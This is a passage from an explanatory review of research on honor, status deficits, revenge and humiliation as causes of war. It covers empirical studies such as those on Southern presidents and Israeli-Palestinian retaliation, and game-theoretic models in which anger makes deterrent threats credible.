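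Lebow expects wars fought for standing to become rarer because starting a war no longer earns respect. He points to the American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003, which he thinks lowered both countries' standing, and to opinion polls in which Canada and Japan ranked high without using much force. Once states can earn respect in several ways, one country's gain is less likely to be its neighbor's loss. Lebow wrote this a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One war does not refute a forecast about how often wars happen, but a leader can evidently start one despite widespread condemnation.

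### States with less status than their power suggests

In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) compares states at peace as well as states at war. He argues that leaders are most concerned about status when their country has less of it than they think it deserves. They judge what it deserves by how much status a given amount of power usually brings comparable countries. A state that ranks third in power among its peers but eighth in status would have a deficit.

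Researchers cannot observe status directly, so they have long estimated a state's status by counting the diplomats that other countries send to it. Network methods like Renshon's improve on this by considering which countries sent them. As Dafoe and his coauthors put it, a British diplomat in 1817 was a better sign of a country's status than a Swedish one. Renshon then used an algorithm to sort states into communities, because governments seem to compare themselves with particular peers rather than with the whole world. China, for example, is more likely to compare itself with the United States than with Belize.

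Renshon found that states with a status deficit were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, especially when the deficit was within their own community. The relationship is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this does not show that the effect is large. He also found that states that started a conflict gained status over the next five and ten years, as did states that won one.

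The main weakness is the measure of status, because countries exchange diplomats for many reasons besides respect, including trade and security. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Renshon's book about status, Barry O'Neill focused on how hard it is to separate status from power. Joslyn Barnhart asked whose opinion a dissatisfied state is trying to change. She concluded that Germany's bid for world-power status before 1914, one of Renshon's own cases, was aimed almost entirely at Britain and France. A measure that adds up recognition from many countries could obscure how much Germany received from those two.

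Status deficits could be associated with war even if nobody cared about status. Recognition tends to lag behind power, so a rising state will often have a deficit just when its growth is creating a commitment problem. But in a preventive war, the declining state would be expected to attack first, whereas Renshon found that the state with the deficit is more likely to start the conflict. That favors his explanation, provided that historians have correctly identified who started each conflict.

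The evidence that fighting raises status is weaker. Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting?*, argues that researchers controlled for military and economic strength incorrectly, by assuming that a country's diplomatic rank changes linearly with it. Because powerful states also fight more often, this mistake can make status gains from strength look like gains from fighting. When Ward corrected it, the estimated benefit of starting a dispute disappeared and the benefit of winning one shrank.

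Ward's result does not affect the link between status deficits and starting conflicts, since leaders may fight for status without getting it. But it counts against the idea that governments fight because they have learned that fighting raises their status. It also fits Lebow's belief that war no longer earns respect, although Lebow thinks this change is recent and Ward's correction applies to the general pattern.

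### Southern and non-Southern presidents

The ideal test of whether honor affects how a state behaves would vary how much its leaders care about honor and hold everything else constant. American presidential elections come closer to this than most events, because about a third of presidents grew up in the South, which has a well-documented culture of honor, and voters seldom choose a president mainly for foreign policy reasons. Three of the Southerners took office only because a non-Southern president had died.

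*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compares how the United States behaved under Southern and other presidents in militarized disputes, confrontations in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. According to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*, the study covered 36 presidents and 215 disputes with a single opponent between 1816 and 2010. Eleven presidents counted as Southern, from James Madison to George W. Bush. A president qualified if he was born and raised in the South, or if he was either born or raised there and also made his political career there.

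Under Southern presidents, disputes were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. We would expect this pattern if honor makes it more painful for a leader to back down. Such a leader will hold out longer, escalate further and more often outlast an opponent who finds yielding easier.

However, Southern presidents did not get into more disputes than other presidents. In the earlier version of the study, in his dissertation, Dafoe reports about 1.6 disputes a year for both groups. He argues that this counts against the most obvious rival explanation, that Southerners like fighting, because people who like fighting should start more fights. He also checked whether racial contempt for foreign opponents could explain the pattern, but non-Southern presidents had a slightly larger share of disputes with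 non-white countries. Matching presidents by party did not remove the pattern.

Southern politicians showed the same combination of caution and stubbornness over Vietnam. Richard Russell of Georgia, who led the Southern senators, was wary of getting involved because he thought the country could not turn back once committed. After the war began, he and his allies became the firmest opponents of withdrawal. Lyndon Johnson, a Texan, also hesitated before escalating, and he saw the war as a test of his own manliness and the nation's honor. The historian Fredrik Logevall argues that Kennedy would not have escalated as Johnson did, but nobody can check this.

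The main weakness is the small number of presidents. Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* points out that it is hard to generalize from only eleven Southerners. Having hundreds of disputes does not solve this, because disputes under the same president share his temperament, advisers and times. Dafoe and Caughey allowed for this by repeatedly shuffling the label "Southern" at random among the presidents to see how often chance alone would produce differences as favorable to their theory. In the dissertation version, with 192 disputes, this happened about 3 percent of the time.

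They then repeated the test in 96 variations, changing which disputes they included, how they classified doubtful cases such as Harry Truman, and which non-Southern presidents they matched with each Southerner. The typical result rose to about 7 percent, just above the conventional 5 percent limit. The evidence is suggestive, but a few unusual presidencies could account for it.

The comparison also doesn't show why the Southern presidents were reluctant to back down. Dafoe's cost of backing down could represent personal shame, a belief that rivals exploit weakness, or fear of voters who share the culture of honor.

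### What the three designs establish about honor

Lebow, Renshon, and Dafoe and Caughey studied different steps on the way to war, and the evidence is best for what happens after a confrontation has begun. The comparison of presidents gives credible reason to think that leaders who care more about honor escalate further and hold out longer, although the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

The evidence that honor leads states to start wars is weaker. Renshon's association suggests that it does, but his study uses diplomatic exchanges to measure status and cannot fully rule out other effects of shifting power. Dafoe's comparison of presidents adds no support, since Southern presidents entered disputes no more often than others did. Dafoe concludes from his research that concern for reputation is an "extremely important cause of war", but the comparison supports a narrower claim, because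 most militarized disputes stop well short of war and the use of force can mean a single clash.

No one has established what share of wars would not have happened without a concern for honor. Lebow's count of 62 wars comes closest, but it measures how often he found the motive, not how often it was decisive. Still, the count makes it hard for a general theory of war to ignore honor as a rare motive. It also fits the other two findings, because if wounded status or a fear of losing face pushes leaders toward fighting, historians should find those motives in many of the wars that followed.

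The three designs provide even less evidence about whether leaders valued respect for its own sake. For an opponent in a crisis, this may matter less than knowing when backing down becomes damaging. Russell could argue against intervention in Vietnam until the United States had committed itself. A government that wants its rival to give way has the best chance before the rival has taken a public stand.

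## Humiliation, revenge and cycles of retaliation

A government cannot undo an injury it has inflicted, and the injured side may want to hurt it even after the original dispute has stopped mattering. Lebow attributes 11 of the 94 wars he studied to revenge. In many smaller conflicts, each side describes its own attacks as retaliation for the other's.

### From injury to retaliation

Suppose a border guard shoots and kills a farmer from the neighboring country. The family suffers the same loss whether the guard fired deliberately or by accident, but they are much more likely to want revenge if it was deliberate. Before their grief turns into anger at someone, they have to judge that the shooting was unjust and decide whom to blame. If nothing satisfies the anger, it may become a wish to make the offender suffer. The process can stop at several points. For example, proof of an accident weakens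 the blame, and a trial of the guard may satisfy the anger.

For the shooting to lead to war, people who never knew the farmer also have to feel the injury as their own. They then have to decide whether to blame the guard, his army or everyone across the border. If their government seems unable to respond, they may feel humiliated as well as angry.

*Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) argues that intention matters so much because it shows how much the offender cares about the victim's welfare. The paper expresses this as a ratio of the weight he gives the victim's welfare to the weight he gives his own. Someone with a ratio of one half would take $1 for himself even if this cost the other person as much as $2. Someone with a ratio of zero would impose any loss on the other person for the smallest gain. An enemy has a negative ratio and would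 accept a loss himself to harm the other person.

A deliberate injury may show the victim that this ratio is lower than they had assumed and that more injuries are likely, whereas an accident gives them no information about it. The victim's expectations also matter. Parents put up with burdens from their children that they would not accept from a neighbor, because they never expected the children to weigh their parents' welfare equally.

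### Revenge and forgiveness as evolved systems

McCullough and colleagues compare revenge to a cough, which is unpleasant but part of the body's defenses, whereas psychotherapists have often treated the desire for revenge as a disease and forgiveness as the cure. They acknowledge that revenge does harm, citing estimates that it plays a part in 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide. Like *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, their article traces revenge to its use as a deterrent, but it also sets out the conditions retaliation must meet to deter.

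Suppose an attacker gains 2 by imposing a loss of 1 on a victim, who then retaliates and imposes a loss of 3 on the attacker. The attacker ends up worse off by 1, but the victim has recovered nothing. Retaliation benefits the victim only if it changes how others act later. The attacker has to connect the retaliation with the attack, remember it and expect the same response next time. Bystanders can also learn to expect retaliation, though they will learn little from someone who retaliates only occasionally.

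Revenge can also destroy a relationship that the victim would have been better off keeping. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, for forgiveness, which inhibits revenge and prompts the victim to signal goodwill. Whether the victim forgives depends on how likely the offender is to do more harm and how valuable the relationship is. If they are right, a shopkeeper will be quicker to forgive a regular supplier who apologizes than a stranger who has threatened to come back.

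There is good evidence that people behave better when others can retaliate. In one common experiment, a player divides a sum of money with a stranger. Players offer about 40 percent on average if the stranger can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, but about 28 percent if the stranger has no say. In another experiment, students could give what they believed were electric shocks to someone who had insulted their essays. They chose weaker shocks if they expected to swap places with that person afterwards.

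To be useful, retaliation also has to depend on what the other person did. In laboratory negotiations lasting 250 rounds, pairs who punished in response to punishment rewarded each other more often, while those who punished regardless of the other's actions did so less. These results show that retaliation can be useful today in small groups where people know who did what. They fit the claim that revenge evolved because it deterred harm, but they cannot establish it.

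The theory also may not apply to war. McCullough and colleagues model individuals and take no position on whether the same psychology evolved to govern conflict between groups. They count harm to an offender's relatives and allies as revenge because it indirectly harms the offender. In a war, retaliation often kills civilians who had no say in the original attack, so whether it deters another attack depends on how much the leaders who ordered the first one care about those deaths.

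### What avengers want

One objection is that people who take revenge seem to want the offender to get what he deserves, and to pay little attention to whether punishing him will prevent further offenses. Drivers retaliate against strangers they will never meet again. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players paid to punish selfish members of their group even though everyone changed groups after each round, so they would not benefit if the offender behaved better afterward.

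Retributivism is the belief in punishment as "just repayment" for wrongdoing, whatever its consequences. The political scientist Rachel Stein reports in her dissertation, *Crime, punishment, and war* (2012), that studies in several fields have found it to be the main reason Americans support harsh criminal penalties. She found that it also influences what people think about punishment between private individuals and between states.

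Both accounts can be right, because the motive for revenge can differ from its evolved function. A desire for just repayment could have spread because it deterred attackers, even if avengers never thought about deterrence. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* traces the expectation of nuclear retaliation to this willingness to punish when there is nothing left to gain.

However, this answer means that evidence about what avengers want cannot refute the evolutionary account. A better test is whether revenge has the features a deterrent would need. For instance, people should retaliate more in front of witnesses, because witnesses can learn from it. One study found that the presence of a third person doubled the chance that an argument between two men in the street would turn violent. But McCullough and colleagues acknowledge that not every experiment has found that observers make victims more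 likely to punish.

In the blog post *What Does Revenge Want?*, McCullough concludes that "revenge wants deterrence". He disputes the common view that revenge disappoints the people who take it, citing experiments by Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues. They found that revenge could be as satisfying as people had hoped, especially when the offender accepted the lesson and decided to change.

Gollwitzer's results do not quite show this, because an offender who accepts the lesson also admits having done wrong, and the avenger may care more about the admission. A study could separate the two by comparing how avengers respond to an offender who is sorry but could never repeat the offense and to one who is not sorry but is too frightened to repeat it.

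The difference matters for peace settlements. If the injured side wants the offender to admit guilt, and the offender only promises to behave, there may still be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

### Vengeful publics and wars started by democracies

In *War and Revenge* (2015), Stein argues that differences in how strongly voters believe in revenge help explain why some democracies start more conflicts than others. Where that belief is stronger, leaders can build support for a war more easily, even if they want it for reasons other than revenge.

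Comparable surveys about revenge do not exist for every democracy and decade, so Stein used the death penalty as a proxy for public attitudes toward revenge. She found that democracies that had kept the death penalty for longer were significantly more likely to start conflicts.

Evidence about individuals supports the proxy. In *An Eye for an Eye* (2006), Liberman found that Americans who favored the death penalty were more hawkish about the wars against Iraq in both 1991 and 2003, after controlling for ideology and other factors. In *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture* (2013), he asked students about cases such as a state that sponsors terrorism against a rival. Students who believed more strongly in retribution were more willing to punish these states, and not simply because they had more faith in the use of force. They were also much more likely to support the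 death penalty.

The inference from individuals to countries is weaker. Whether a country keeps the death penalty depends on its government as well as its voters. France abolished it in 1981 although polls found that a majority supported it, so the number of years before abolition does not always measure how vengeful the public is. This complicates Stein's argument that public opinion, not institutions, explains the differences between democracies. Countries that abolished the death penalty early also differ from the rest in other ways. Many are European states in the same alliances, and membership might itself make them less likely to start conflicts.

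Stein's work on drone strikes suggests another way a belief in revenge could make war easier. According to Good Authority, a political science website, she argues that many Americans find it easier to keep supporting strikes that kill innocent people because of the "righteousness of punishing evildoers". If that is right, reports of civilian deaths will reduce support for a war less among people who see it as punishment.

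### Humiliated states and third parties

Revenge targets the party that did the wrong, but the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that humiliated states also attack countries that had nothing to do with their humiliation. A state that believes it has unfairly lost status wants to show itself and others that it still deserves its former rank. It can do this by defeating a weaker state, which is safer than attacking the one that humiliated it. Barnhart presented this theory in *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017) and developed it in a book, *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020).

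Barnhart's main example is France, which expected a quick victory over Prussia in 1870 but lost the war and Alsace-Lorraine. The victors marched through Paris and proclaimed their emperor at Versailles. In 1881 France seized Tunis rather than attack Germany. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, encouraged the seizure to distract the French from revenge. When Britain intervened alone in Egypt the next year, French leaders felt slighted again and decided to annex part of the Congo. The people of Tunis and the Congo had not wronged France, so they had nothing to make amends for.

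Deborah Larson summarizes the book's statistical results in her review in *Roundtable XXIII-48* (2022). States that had lost a war were 42 percent more likely to start a conflict in the following ten years than states that had not. These conflicts range from threats to full-scale wars. If an undefeated state had a 10 percent chance of starting one, a defeated state would have a chance of about 14 percent. After twenty years, great powers were more likely to attack states that had played no part in their defeat, whereas minor powers more often attacked the state that had beaten them.

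Attacks on third parties are hard to explain as attempts to look tough because, as Larson points out, beating a weak country should not make a state's threats more believable to a strong one. This favors Barnhart's view that the attackers are trying to recover their dignity.

But Michael Masterson, another reviewer, notes that besides humiliating a country, defeat can change its economy, domestic politics, military doctrine and relations with other states, any of which might lead to further conflict. The best evidence that humiliation has a separate effect is that the risk of a new conflict also rose after defeats by weaker opponents, which should be especially humiliating. A state that only wanted what it had failed to win in the last war would have the same reason to fight again whoever had beaten it.

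The French example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Joseph Parent objects that several European empires expanded in much the same way at the time, though only France had lost the Franco-Prussian War. Barnhart can reply that France started the race for colonies and the others joined to avoid being left behind. But if Britain and Germany could join without a humiliating defeat, perhaps France could have started it for similar reasons.

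Barnhart also ran survey experiments in which Americans read about American military failures or about other countries' disrespect for American rights. These readers were more willing to support aggressive policies than people who had read nothing, but anger accounted for more of the difference than humiliation or shame did.

### Do both Israelis and Palestinians retaliate?

To study retaliation directly, researchers need a conflict with frequent, precisely dated attacks. Many have used the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. By January 2005, more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis had died. Diplomats and journalists often called the conflict a cycle of violence, and *The Cycle of Violence?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2008) used daily death counts to test that description.

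Their method treats the deaths on one side as a reaction to earlier deaths on the other. Let *P*<sub>t</sub> and *I*<sub>t</sub> be the numbers of Palestinians and Israelis killed on day *t*. The equation for Israel's reaction is

*P*<sub>t</sub> = α + Σ β<sub>j</sub> *I*<sub>t−j</sub> + Σ γ<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>t−j</sub> + other factors,

where *j* runs over the previous 14 days and the other factors include the day of the week and political events. The β terms show whether recent Israeli deaths help to predict today's Palestinian deaths, once we know how many Palestinians died recently. If they do, economists say that Israeli deaths "Granger-cause" Palestinian deaths, which is a statement about prediction and not about cause in the usual sense. A second equation, with the two sides exchanged, describes the Palestinian reaction.

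Jaeger and Paserman found that Israel reacted predictably to Palestinian violence, but found no evidence that Palestinians reacted to Israeli violence. They estimated that each Israeli death eventually led to 2.19 Palestinian deaths, and each Palestinian death to 0.25 Israeli deaths. The second estimate had a standard error of 0.15, so it was too uncertain to rule out either a real Palestinian reaction or none at all.

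Counting only deaths can miss retaliation, since an attack that kills nobody may still be revenge. In *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (2010), Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher counted Qassam rockets fired from Gaza, most of which killed no one, as well as deaths. With the rockets included, Palestinian violence did follow Israeli violence.

The statisticians Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, raised two objections. The usual significance tests can mislead when the errors are far from a bell curve, as they are here because most days had no deaths and a few had many. The level of violence may also have drifted over the years, and two series that drift together can look related when they are not. In *Reply to Golan et al* (2011), Haushofer and his coauthors answered that they had tested for drift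 and allowed for differences between years, and that a new analysis confirmed their result.

In *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock challenged Jaeger and Paserman without adding the rockets. When they shortened the window from 14 days to 8, the length favored by standard criteria, the probability of getting such a strong Palestinian reaction by chance fell from 23 percent to about 7 percent, which is suggestive but still above the conventional limit of 5 percent. Models designed for data with many zeros gave clearer evidence that both sides retaliated.

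Asali and his coauthors also calculated how many deaths one side's reaction would cause if the other side did not strike back. Suppose ten Israeli deaths lead directly to six Palestinian deaths, and each Palestinian death is followed by another 0.4 on average as Israeli operations continue. The total is then 6/(1 − 0.4), or ten Palestinian deaths. Using the original 14-day window, they estimated 1.32 Palestinian deaths for each Israeli death and 0.094 Israeli deaths for each Palestinian death, or about one for every eleven.

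Differences in the ability to retaliate could explain this gap, so it does not show that Israelis wanted revenge more. Israel had an air force and a unified command, while Palestinians faced severe restrictions on movement, and Israeli forces prevented many attacks. A Palestinian group might therefore decide immediately to retaliate but succeed only weeks later, or not at all. On balance, the later studies make it likely that both sides retaliated and that daily deaths were a poor measure of Palestinian retaliation.

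Retaliation by both sides does not have to produce an endless cycle. In *Not a Cycle of Violence*, Abrahams, Berman and colleagues (2018) studied more than 16,000 rockets and mortars fired from Gaza and 8,800 Israeli airstrikes between 2007 and 2014. They grouped the attacks into 312 episodes separated by at least two days of calm. More than half of the episodes ended within a day, and in 61 percent only one side attacked. Fewer than 30 percent included an attack, a retaliation and a counter-retaliation. The calm afterwards lasted about as long whether or not the episode had included such an exchange, so Israeli retaliation seemed neither to deter nor to provoke the next episode.

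These percentages are a poor measure of how the violence was distributed across episodes. A single rocket followed by two quiet days counts as one episode, and so does a war with more than 2,000 bursts of airstrikes. Most episodes could be isolated attacks even if most of the deaths occurred in long exchanges.

The study also reports that militants in Gaza started 91 percent of the episodes, but it counts only airstrikes, rockets and mortars. If a ground raid or a killing in the West Bank provoked a rocket, the study still counts the rocket as the first move. Discover's *Israel and Palestine Are Both Fighting Back* says the question of who is to blame for the conflict as a whole "can't be answered by looking at day-to-day variations".

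### Why timing cannot reveal the motive

Even perfect data on who attacked when would not show that anyone acted from revenge. On March 27, 2002, a Palestinian suicide bomber killed 28 people at a Passover dinner in the Israeli town of Netanya, at the end of a month in which more than 100 Israelis had died. Israel then launched a large offensive in the West Bank. Anger would explain the timing, but it would also make sense if Israel wanted to catch the people preparing the next bombing or show that such attacks would be punished. The government may also have expected less foreign criticism than usual.

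A quick response is not a sign of hot anger either. Abrahams and his coauthors point out that a side that wants its retaliation to deter has good reason to strike soon, so that everyone connects the punishment with the offense. A calculating government could therefore respond as quickly as an enraged one, or even sooner if the enraged one needed months to prepare.

A lack of response is just as ambiguous. Jaeger and Paserman's 2005 draft says an attack may provoke the other side to revenge, deter it from violence, or destroy its means to respond. The equations measure only the combined effect. If an Israeli raid angers Palestinians enough to cause five more attacks, but also frightens or disables enough fighters to prevent five, the estimate will be zero even though the wish for revenge was strong.

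Whom a side retaliates against can be evidence of its motives. In *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman found that Palestinian deaths rose after killings of Israelis claimed by groups linked to Fatah, the ruling Palestinian party. They found no similar pattern after killings claimed by Hamas and other factions. A government driven only by grief and anger should respond to an Israeli death whoever caused it. Jaeger and Paserman suggest that Israel responded differently because of the factions' positions on negotiating a two-state solution, which would make its response at least partly strategic. This explanation is conjecture, and Israel may have responded to Hamas in ways that did not affect the number of deaths in the following days.

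A stronger test would look for cases in which a side seeking revenge would act differently from one pursuing strategic goals. A side that retaliates in secret, or against an enemy that can no longer do harm, gains little deterrence, so revenge is the more likely motive. If it ignores a painful attack because a ceasefire is more useful, it is probably acting strategically.

### When humiliation leads to inaction

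Humiliation does not always make people readier to support violence. In a 2008 article, *Humiliation and the Inertia Effect*, Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran reported on studies of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Those who felt more humiliated by the Israeli occupation were less likely to support suicide attacks on Israelis. But humiliation also made people less willing to support a compromise. Ginges and Atran called this an inertia effect because it discouraged action of either kind.

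The result makes sense if humiliation contains feelings that lead to different behavior. *Comment on McCauley (2017)* lists anger, shame, depression and a sense of powerlessness among them. Anger prepares people to attack, but people who feel powerless expect an attack to fail. Whether a humiliated person fights may depend on which feeling is stronger. That would also explain why, in Barnhart's experiments, anger accounted for more of the support for aggression than humiliation did. Her participants were citizens of a superpower reading about setbacks, and had much less reason to feel powerless than people living under occupation.

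Barnhart also expects a state that has suffered heavy losses to avoid risks until it has recovered, because another failure would humiliate it further. After the Crimean War, the Russian foreign minister Alexander Gorchakov said Russia was "concentrating", by which he meant rebuilding at home. On this view, humiliation can delay a conflict but still make it more likely in the long run.

Parent objects that such a theory is hard to refute. If a humiliated state may attack the victor, attack someone else, build weapons or do nothing for twenty years, then almost any later behavior seems to confirm it. Brian Rathbun, who introduced the reviews, also notes that it is hard to predict which path a state will take. Relative strength partly explains the choice, but Larson doubts that it explains it fully, because weak states can take revenge by less demanding means than war. Her example is Russia's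 interference in the 2016 American election.

Politicians also influence how long humiliation lasts. The period that Chinese writers call the century of national humiliation began with the First Opium War in 1839, but the slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular only in 1915, when hardly anyone could remember the war. Politicians who revive an old injury may feel it sincerely, or may use it to justify something they already wanted to do.

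Humiliation therefore seems to make aggression more likely when people are angry as well as ashamed and believe they can win, but it does not cause war as a general rule. Peace after a humiliating settlement is weak evidence that the losing side has accepted it, since people who feel too powerless to fight may still refuse to compromise.

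## How anger can make a threat credible

An attacker who knows that the victim will want revenge may decide not to attack. A government that only weighs gains and losses has a harder time deterring attacks, because once an attack has succeeded, it will accept the loss if it would lose more by striking back than it could recover. An attacker who expects this has little reason to fear retaliation.

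### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Many threats are credible because the threatener would want to carry them out anyway, as when a country that would gain by defending itself warns that it will fight. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) was more interested in threats of an act that the threatener "would have no incentive to perform", such as massive retaliation for a small encroachment or ramming a car that does not give way. The threatener never gains by carrying out such a threat, but does gain by having no choice about it, because the other side is less likely to provoke retaliation that is certain to follow.

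In Schelling's best-known illustration, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility and gained nothing.

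People can also bind themselves by staking their reputation or by handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) mentions anger only briefly. A threatener can pretend to want revenge so badly that he would carry out the threat even if it hurt him, but Schelling thought this option was probably "most readily available to the truly revengeful". In his example, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling concluded more generally that being visibly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict.

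Schelling did not ask why people have this useful weakness. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank proposed that emotions persist partly because they make threats and promises credible. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), Hirshleifer argued that an emotional person will do things that a self-interested one would only promise or threaten to do. In *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), he distinguished two types of emotion. Affections are lasting good or ill will toward particular people, such as love or hatred. Passions, such as anger and gratitude, are responses to what someone has just done.

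Hirshleifer also held that any such theory must show that emotional people, competing with calculating ones over many generations, end up with more food, safety or wealth, and not just the satisfaction of revenge.

Frank developed the argument in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) summarizes Frank as arguing that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. One of Frank's examples is a thief who wants a $200 briefcase. Pressing charges would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so the thief can safely steal from an owner who cares only about money. An owner known for losing his temper over theft will probably keep the briefcase and never have to go to court.

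### A deterrence game

A simple game shows what anger must change to make a threat credible. A challenger decides whether to attack. If the challenger attacks, the defender decides whether to give in or retaliate.

| Outcome | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 6 |
| Attack, and the defender gives in | 8 | 2 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | 1 | 1 |

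After an attack, a selfish defender gets 2 by giving in and 1 by retaliating, so it gives in. The challenger foresees this and attacks, because it gets 8 by attacking and 4 by not attacking. The defender would like to threaten retaliation, but the challenger has no reason to believe the threat.

If the challenger believed the defender's threat to retaliate, its best choice would be to stay away, and the defender would never have to act on the threat. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side gains by changing its own plan alone. They usually dismiss this one because a selfish defender would not retaliate once an attack had happened. The threat is credible only if the defender has a reason to prefer retaliation at that point.

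### How frustration supplies the reason

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, derive that reason from an old idea in psychology, that people become aggressive when something unexpectedly denies them what they wanted. They measure frustration as the payoff a player expected at the start minus the best payoff that player can still get. If the difference is negative, frustration is zero. In the version they call simple anger, a frustrated defender acts to maximize

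own payoff − θ × frustration × the challenger's payoff,

where θ (theta) measures how prone the defender is to anger. A selfish defender has a θ of zero.

Suppose the defender expected peace, which would give it a payoff of 6. After an attack, the best it can get is 2, so its frustration is 4.

- Giving in is worth 2 − θ × 4 × 8 = 2 − 32θ.
- Retaliating is worth 1 − θ × 4 × 1 = 1 − 4θ.

If the defender retaliates, the challenger loses 7 units and the defender loses 1. The defender's frustration is 4, so the challenger's loss is worth 4 × 7 × θ, or 28θ, to the defender. The defender therefore retaliates if 28θ is greater than 1, which means θ is greater than 1/28. If θ is 1/8, for example, giving in is worth −2 to the defender and retaliating is worth 0.5. A challenger who knows this stays away, and the defender keeps its 6.

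Now suppose the same defender expected the attack and planned to give in. It expected only 2 and can still get 2, so its frustration is zero. The term with θ disappears, and the defender gives in as a selfish defender would. The challenger therefore attacks, as the defender expected.

Peace and submission can each sustain themselves, even if the defender has the same temper in both. A government that has had a quiet border for decades may react furiously to a raid that a government used to yearly raids would tolerate. In the bargaining example at the start, the value B put on hurting A was a fixed number, *r*. Here it depends on what the defender expected, which helps explain why the same injury can lead to war in one case and a protest note in another.

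Unlike anger, hatred, one of Hirshleifer's affections, does not depend on surprise. Suppose the defender subtracts a fixed fraction *h* of the challenger's payoff from its own, whatever the challenger does. It will then retaliate after an attack if *h* exceeds 1/7, even if it expected the attack. Moderate hatred can therefore deter more reliably than anger. But if the defender can also strike first, leaving each side with a payoff of 1, it prefers to do so when *h* exceeds 5/3, even if the challenger has behaved well. The challenger then gains nothing by holding back. Deterrence requires a credible promise to leave the challenger alone if it complies, and a defender with this much hatred cannot make one.

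### How words can choose between peace and submission

The model doesn't determine whether a challenger and a defender will end up in peace or submission. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) suggest in *Credible Threats* that a spoken threat can determine which occurs. In ordinary game theory, a message that doesn't change the payoffs would not affect the outcome, because a selfish defender would give in regardless of what it had said beforehand.

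Their game has the same structure as the one above, with payoffs in dollars. If the first player shares, the first gets $7 and the second gets $13. If the first player grabs, the second can either accept $3 and leave the first with $17, or punish and leave both with nothing. A second player who expected $13 has a frustration of 10 after a grab, and will punish if θ exceeds 3/170.

The second player now announces, "If you grab, I will punish you." If the first player believes him, she will share. If he sees that she believes him, he starts to count on the $13, and a grab would then make him angry enough to punish. The announcement becomes true because it changes what he expects. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the second player makes the threat and the first player shares, although she would have grabbed without it. They also report experimental support.

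The proof shows that a threat can work in this way, not that it must. It is also consistent for the first player to ignore all such announcements and for the second player to have learned to expect that. Governments that have issued many empty warnings may be in the second player's position.

A threat might also anger the person who receives it. Dufwenberg and colleagues consider a first player who expected to get away with a grab, is frustrated by the threat and grabs out of spite. They show that in their model this cannot happen in an equilibrium where neither player chooses at random. The second player would expect mutual ruin as soon as he made the threat, so the grab would not frustrate him and he would accept his $3. This argument depends on measuring frustration only in money, so the model does not cover a leader who resents an ultimatum because it is insulting.

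### Anger that deters less than it should

Even in the model, the same temper can deter a large attack but not a smaller one. Suppose the challenger takes only half as much, so that if the defender gives in, the challenger ends up with 6 and the defender with 4. The defender is less frustrated, by 2 instead of 4, and would lose more by retaliating, 3 instead of 1. It retaliates only if θ exceeds 3/10, more than eight times the earlier threshold. A defender with a θ of 1/8 would retaliate against the full attack but not against this one.

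A challenger who then tries to take the other half runs a greater risk. If the defender had expected to keep its 4, the threshold for this second attempt is only 1/14, because the defender has less to lose by fighting. But if the defender learned from the first theft to expect another, it will not be frustrated and will give in again. A patient challenger therefore does best to make each loss look like part of a pattern that everyone already accepts.

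To deter an attack, anger must also be directed at the attacker. In the simple version of the model, a frustrated player is hostile to everyone, guilty or not, and Battigalli and colleagues give an example in which this ruins deterrence. Deterrence would fail in the game above if the defender could give in to the challenger and, at no loss to itself, do at least 7 units of damage to a weak neighbor. Retaliation would do only 7 units of damage to the challenger, so the defender would always prefer to hurt the neighbor, and the challenger could attack safely. Bismarck hoped for a diversion of this kind when he encouraged France to seize Tunis.

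If people get angry only at those whose actions caused the loss, the weak neighbor is safe and the threat against the challenger works again. Battigalli and colleagues cite an experiment that favors this version. Players who were frustrated by bad luck did not take it out on a bystander.

A more forgiving defender also asks whether the challenger meant to do harm. In the model, this destroys the peaceful equilibrium unless players choose at random, even though the attack being deterred is deliberate. The standard definition of equilibrium requires each side to keep its beliefs about the other's plans whatever happens. A defender who was certain that the challenger planned to stay away must therefore treat an attack as an accident. The defender then feels no anger and gives in, so nothing deters the challenger from attacking. Battigalli and colleagues call this feature of the definition questionable,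 and a real government whose neighbor had just invaded would change its mind about the neighbor's plans. Even so, a defender who forgives accidents gives an attacker reason to disguise an attack as one, for instance by blaming soldiers who supposedly lost their way.

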